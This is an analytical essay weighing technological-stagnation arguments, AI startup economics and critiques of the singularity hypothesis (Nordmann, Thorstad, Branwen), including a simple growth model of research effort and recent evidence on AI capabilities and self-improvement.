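The third essay, "Andreessen-Horowitz craps on 'AI' startups from a great height", drew on a warning from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) that AI startups have worse economics than software companies. A software company spends almost nothing to supply another copy of its program. If it takes in $100 from customers and spends $20 serving them, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after those costs, is 80 percent. An AI company also has to pay for the computing behind every answer, and often for people to prepare data and handle unusual cases. If it spends $50 to bring in the same $100, its margin is 50 percent, and sales growth alone won't improve it.

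Locklin's source here was unusually good. A firm that invests in startups has every reason to praise them, so its doubts deserve more weight than its enthusiasm. The firm later became more hopeful. a16z's *The economic case for generative AI and foundation models* maintains that older AI startups struggled even though their technology worked, but argues that companies built on large general-purpose models look very different. This opinion suits the firm's business, so it deserves less weight, and the companies' own financial accounts matter more.

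A company that develops its own models pays for computing both to train the next model and to produce each answer. It can therefore lose money overall while earning a healthy margin on each customer. The 2020 warning was about that margin, so neither an overall loss nor fast-growing sales would show whether it was right.

Even weak margins would not show that AI companies sell only promises. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* lists work that AI already does, such as cleaning data, drafting text and proving theorems. A company can lose money on a product that works, so weak margins are a reason to doubt the investment more than the technology.

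The grander promises matter most to investors. The same essay estimates that private investment in AI is at least ten times what the American government has spent on nanotechnology. It argues that patient public funding let nanotechnology survive the collapse of its grand promises, and that AI would face a violent fall in prices if people stopped believing in human-level machines, though the money is more resilient because the largest investors are established technology companies. Useful AI products could survive such a fall, as lipid nanoparticles survived disappointment about nanobots, but many of their investors might not.

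### What hype proves

Locklin's favourite tool, conditional probability, shows how much a sales pitch should change anyone's mind. Bayes' rule gives

odds after the pitch = odds before × P(pitch if the claim is true) / P(pitch if the claim is false)

If a company would make the same pitch whether or not its claim were true, the pitch has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds that the claim is true. A motive to exaggerate does not make the claim false, but it is a good reason to look for other evidence.

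Hype is evidence against a claim only when sellers hype more because their product is weaker. That sometimes happens. In *Quantum Investment Bros*, Aaronson says that the quantum computing company IonQ gets far more attention than Quantinuum despite weaker hardware, largely because it went public early and put marketing first. But in an older post, *QC ethics and hype*, he found wildly exaggerated claims from recognised leaders of the field with excellent research records. Loud marketing is therefore an unreliable sign of weak technology. People can also suspect critics' motives. After Aaronson criticised IonQ, one of its investors decided that he must be trying to profit from a fall in the share price.

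A long record of broken promises would be better evidence than promoters' motives, because it would give people a reason to doubt the next promise before hearing its details. Locklin's examples can't show how often such promises fail, because he picked them to make his point. The Smil book he reviewed in December 2025 has the same limitation, since it is a history of hype and failure. Its cases include airships, supersonic flight, nuclear fusion and wheat that makes its own fertiliser. To estimate how often such promises come true, somebody would have to list the technologies that people were promoting at a given date and count how many arrived. A list from 2010 would include assemblers and quantum computers, but also mRNA medicines and artificial intelligence.

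## Does stagnation count against forecasts of superintelligence?

Locklin comes closest to connecting stagnation with AI in his December 2025 review of Vaclav Smil's *Invention and Innovation*. He notes with approval that Smil "makes some disapproving sounds at the AI hypewagon", which was just getting going when Smil wrote in 2023, and considers continual progress a myth. Locklin gives no reason of his own there for doubting AI and does not mention superintelligence. Searches found no post by Locklin on superintelligence, AI doom or language models. The argument below is therefore reconstructed from his writing about technology in general.

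In the review, Locklin sorts Smil's cases into three groups. Some inventions helped people but later caused harm, such as leaded petrol and DDT. Others never changed the world as much as their promoters expected, such as airships and nuclear fission. The rest sound wonderful but nobody can make them work, such as fusion reactors and the hyperloop. Fission is an odd choice for the second group, since in his 2010 essay Locklin counted atomic power among the achievements of the years before 1959. He does not say where AI belongs. A sceptic about superintelligence would put AI with fusion, but people who fear superintelligence would put it with leaded petrol, which worked as its makers intended.

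Read together with his older essays, the review suggests this argument:

1. Singularity forecasts extend an exponential rise in technology, and that rise does not exist.
2. Promoters have announced revolutions of this kind before, and the revolutions mostly failed to arrive.
3. Superintelligence is therefore unlikely to arrive soon.

Besides the two premises, the conclusion requires that AI depend on the pace of technology as a whole and that it resemble the failures more than the successes. Many people who accept the stagnation thesis would dispute that AI depends on the general pace. *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, an American Affairs essay on the same book, describes a growing group of scientists, scholars and investors who think the explosive growth of digital technology has hidden slow progress everywhere else. Someone who holds that view can consistently expect rapid progress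 in AI.

### Nordmann on extrapolation

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann compares his own life with his grandmother's as part of an attack on the singularity. He argues that believers misread a chart of productivity, which is nearly flat until about 1750 and then rises steeply. He credits the rise to capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour, and denies that it measures technology. Even if technology had accelerated, he adds, the singularity would still be a simple extrapolation of a past pattern. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, held partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent huge sums to keep to it. Nobody has made a comparable effort in most of the fields to which forecasters apply the same curve.

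Nordmann's best example is communication between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that the method would match speech by 2020. But two measurements are consistent with very different forecasts. Multiplying by 20 every four years would have brought the rate to about 1.4 million bits a minute in 2020, while rising by the same amount each year would have brought it to 173, or about 22 letters. Nordmann thought the real obstacle was the concentration needed to send each bit, which neither projection accounts for.

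This is a good argument against careless forecasting, but it doesn't show that anything is impossible or even far off. One of the essay's readers objected that a history of accelerating technology is only supporting evidence for a singularity, and that what matters is whether anyone can build an AI that improves itself. I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines would be just as strong if cars and aeroplanes had not changed since 1959.

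### Thorstad on self-improvement

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, does challenge Good's argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but questions the hypothesis that self-improving AI will then grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond any human.

He first shows how much growth this requires. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which is too slow for what most writers call an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, has a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. This is hyperbolic growth. World population grew roughly this way for much of the twentieth century. A famous 1960 model projected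 that it would become infinite in 2026, but it is a little over eight billion.

Thorstad then argues that a claim this unusual needs unusually strong evidence, and that there are reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Self-improving AI would also run into physical limits, since somebody has to mine materials, build chip factories and generate electricity.

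A single slow step can hold back everything else, too. If engineers speed up a share p of a program's running time by a factor s, the whole program runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

When p is 0.9 and s is 100, the program runs about 9.2 times faster. Even if s were infinite, it would run only 10 times faster. That is a firm limit on an explosion, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of AI research into one. The slow step may also get faster. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper points out that AI developers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to produce more.

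Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look, because they are measured in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years is therefore improving linearly in rating but exponentially in odds, and the chess results don't show which is the better measure of intelligence.

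Thorstad is most convincing on the burden of proof. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, and his evidence was the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the pattern will last through many rounds of self-improvement. Locklin's history would support this point with more cases of technologies that improved quickly and then levelled off.

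Thorstad's critics say he chose the most extreme version of the singularity hypothesis. *Rebooting the Singularity*, co-written by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes a strong version from a weak one, which its abstract describes as much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. In the discussion under Harris's summary, another commenter says that standard models of economic growth predict hyperbolic growth even with strong diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most human work and an economy can turn its output into more AI workers. A reply defending Thorstad's paper says that he never called diminishing returns decisive, and that an economic boom is different from machines far more intelligent than people. Both sides have a point, and a short model shows where they disagree.

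### A model of research effort

Let A be the level of technology, S the amount of research effort, and A′ the improvement in A each year. Economists often write

A′ = c × S^λ × A^φ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) says how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) says how existing technology affects the next improvement. It is positive if earlier inventions help researchers and negative if the remaining problems are so much harder that each gain comes more slowly than the last.

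While people do the research, S depends on how many scientists there are. Suppose that AI takes over, and that research effort then grows in proportion to technology, so S = kA. Substituting this gives

A′ = a × A^(λ+φ), where a = c × k^λ

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, a × A^(λ+φ−1). If λ + φ is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as technology improves, and A reaches infinity in finite time. If the sum is 1, growth is exponential. If it is less than 1, technology keeps improving but the growth rate falls.

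If λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, and technology starts at 1 and grows at an initial rate of 10 percent a year, then A′ = 0.1 × A^1.5 and A = 1/(1 − 0.05t)², where t is the number of years. If φ is −1 instead, the exponents cancel, so A′ is always 0.1 and A = 1 + 0.1t.

| Years | A when φ = 0.5 | A when φ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 15 | 16 | 2.5 |
| 18 | 100 | 2.8 |
| 19 | 400 | 2.9 |
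| 20 | infinite | 3 |

No real process reaches infinity, so the first column means only that growth speeds up until something outside the model stops it. In the second column, the growth rate has fallen to 3.3 percent by year 20. Ideas are getting harder to find in both cases, since the growth rate would fall if the number of researchers were fixed. The evidence that each percentage gain takes more research than the last is therefore compatible with an explosion.

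A past slowdown doesn't settle the matter either. If human research effort grows at a steady rate n, technology settles into growth at the rate

g = λn / (1 − φ)

Suppose a historian finds that technology once grew by 2 percent a year and now grows by 1 percent. With φ = 0.5, this happens if growth in research effort falls from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent. With φ = −1, it happens if growth in research effort falls from 4 percent to 2 percent. The historian would see the same record in both cases, but replacing the scientists with AI would make growth explode if φ = 0.5 and gradually fade if φ = −1.

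To tell them apart, the historian also has to know how fast research effort was growing. As long as φ is below 1, λ + φ is greater than 1 exactly when technology has been growing faster than the effort put into it. The American economy as a whole does not meet this condition. Nicholas Bloom's team estimates that research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while total factor productivity has roughly tripled. Even if the team overcounted researchers and the true increase was only fivefold, effort still grew faster.

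Computer chips easily meet this condition, although Thorstad treats them as a prime example of diminishing returns. Research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7 percent a year, while the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 41 percent a year. If λ = 1, these rates imply that φ is roughly 0.8 and λ + φ is roughly 1.8. The model therefore predicts explosive growth in microelectronics, which Locklin exempts from his claim of stagnation. His evidence comes mostly from the economy at large, where the model predicts that growth will fade.

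The chip result is not a good reason to expect an explosion, because it assumes that research effort would grow in proportion to technology. A chip with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much research. If AI's usefulness as a researcher grew only with the logarithm of A, any φ below 1 would eventually make the growth rate fall. Thorstad's point about computing power and intelligence therefore matters more to the outcome than his point about ideas getting harder to find.

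### Branwen on diminishing returns

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, considers the stagnation thesis among the most plausible reasons why there might be no singularity. Like Clancy, Branwen writes in *Scientific stagnation* that a growing number of researchers can make up for each one achieving less. Branwen adds that even with this kind of stagnation, someone could still build AI, and some fields could still grow exponentially for a while. Technologies often follow an S-curve, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a plateau, and a slow-moving economy can contain several that are still rising.

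AI might also start a new S-curve. Branwen observes that a healthy genius today is clever in much the same way as one 1,500 years ago, because people can't redesign their own minds. An AI that could redesign itself might not face the limits that slowed human science, and any plateau it reached might be far above human ability.

Some of the notes Branwen collected bear on whether those limits would apply to AI. The economist Benjamin Jones found that great scientists and inventors typically began active research at about 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at about 31 by the end. The share of Nobel-winning physicists who did their prize work by the age of 40 fell from a peak of 78 percent in 1934 to 19 percent by 2000. Jones's explanation is that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. This "burden of knowledge" is different from running out of easy discoveries,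 and it would slow a machine much less if the machine could absorb a whole scientific literature and then be copied. Thorstad concedes this but insists that easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. If Jones's burden caused a large part of the slowdown since the mid-twentieth century, the φ that economists measure from human research is too pessimistic for AI.

Branwen thinks stagnation should make forecasts less certain in both directions. Progress could almost stop for long periods, as in astronomy between the first century BC and the Renaissance. It could also jump suddenly if chips kept improving for years while AI software lagged behind, because the first program good enough to use the spare computing power might then improve very quickly. That danger looks smaller now that AI companies use new chips about as fast as they can get them.

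### The evidence from 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, November 2026). The exponent measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices. Decades of research had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. OpenAI's November paper proves that no method can do better, and the exponent is formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

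The proof counts against the premise that promised revolutions mostly fail to arrive, because AI has answered a question people had worked on for decades. It also supports Thorstad, because even more intelligent machines cannot lower the exponent any further. The exponent applies to very large matrices, so the result alone does not make today's AI systems cheaper to train.

AI has also improved quickly at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues found that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in about a year,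 although the failure rate fell by only two fifths, from 97.5 to 58.7 percent. This improvement also makes the failed promises Locklin cites a poorer guide to AI. It doesn't weaken his claim that technology in general has slowed, because the index doesn't measure progress in fields like aircraft or medicine. The index also only tests whether AI can match competent professionals, a standard far below superintelligence.

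Whether AI is speeding up its own development is less clear. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant acceleration in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of one recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. In the model's terms, S still depended heavily on human researchers and had not begun to grow in proportion to A. This fits Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks and gives some support to Locklin's doubts about exponential curves, although capability was still rising.

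A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026), which describes him as the company's chief. Both accounts could be true if the effect appeared only in the latest models, or if AI was helping a great deal with research that was also getting harder. The October report deserves more weight for now because it included measurements.
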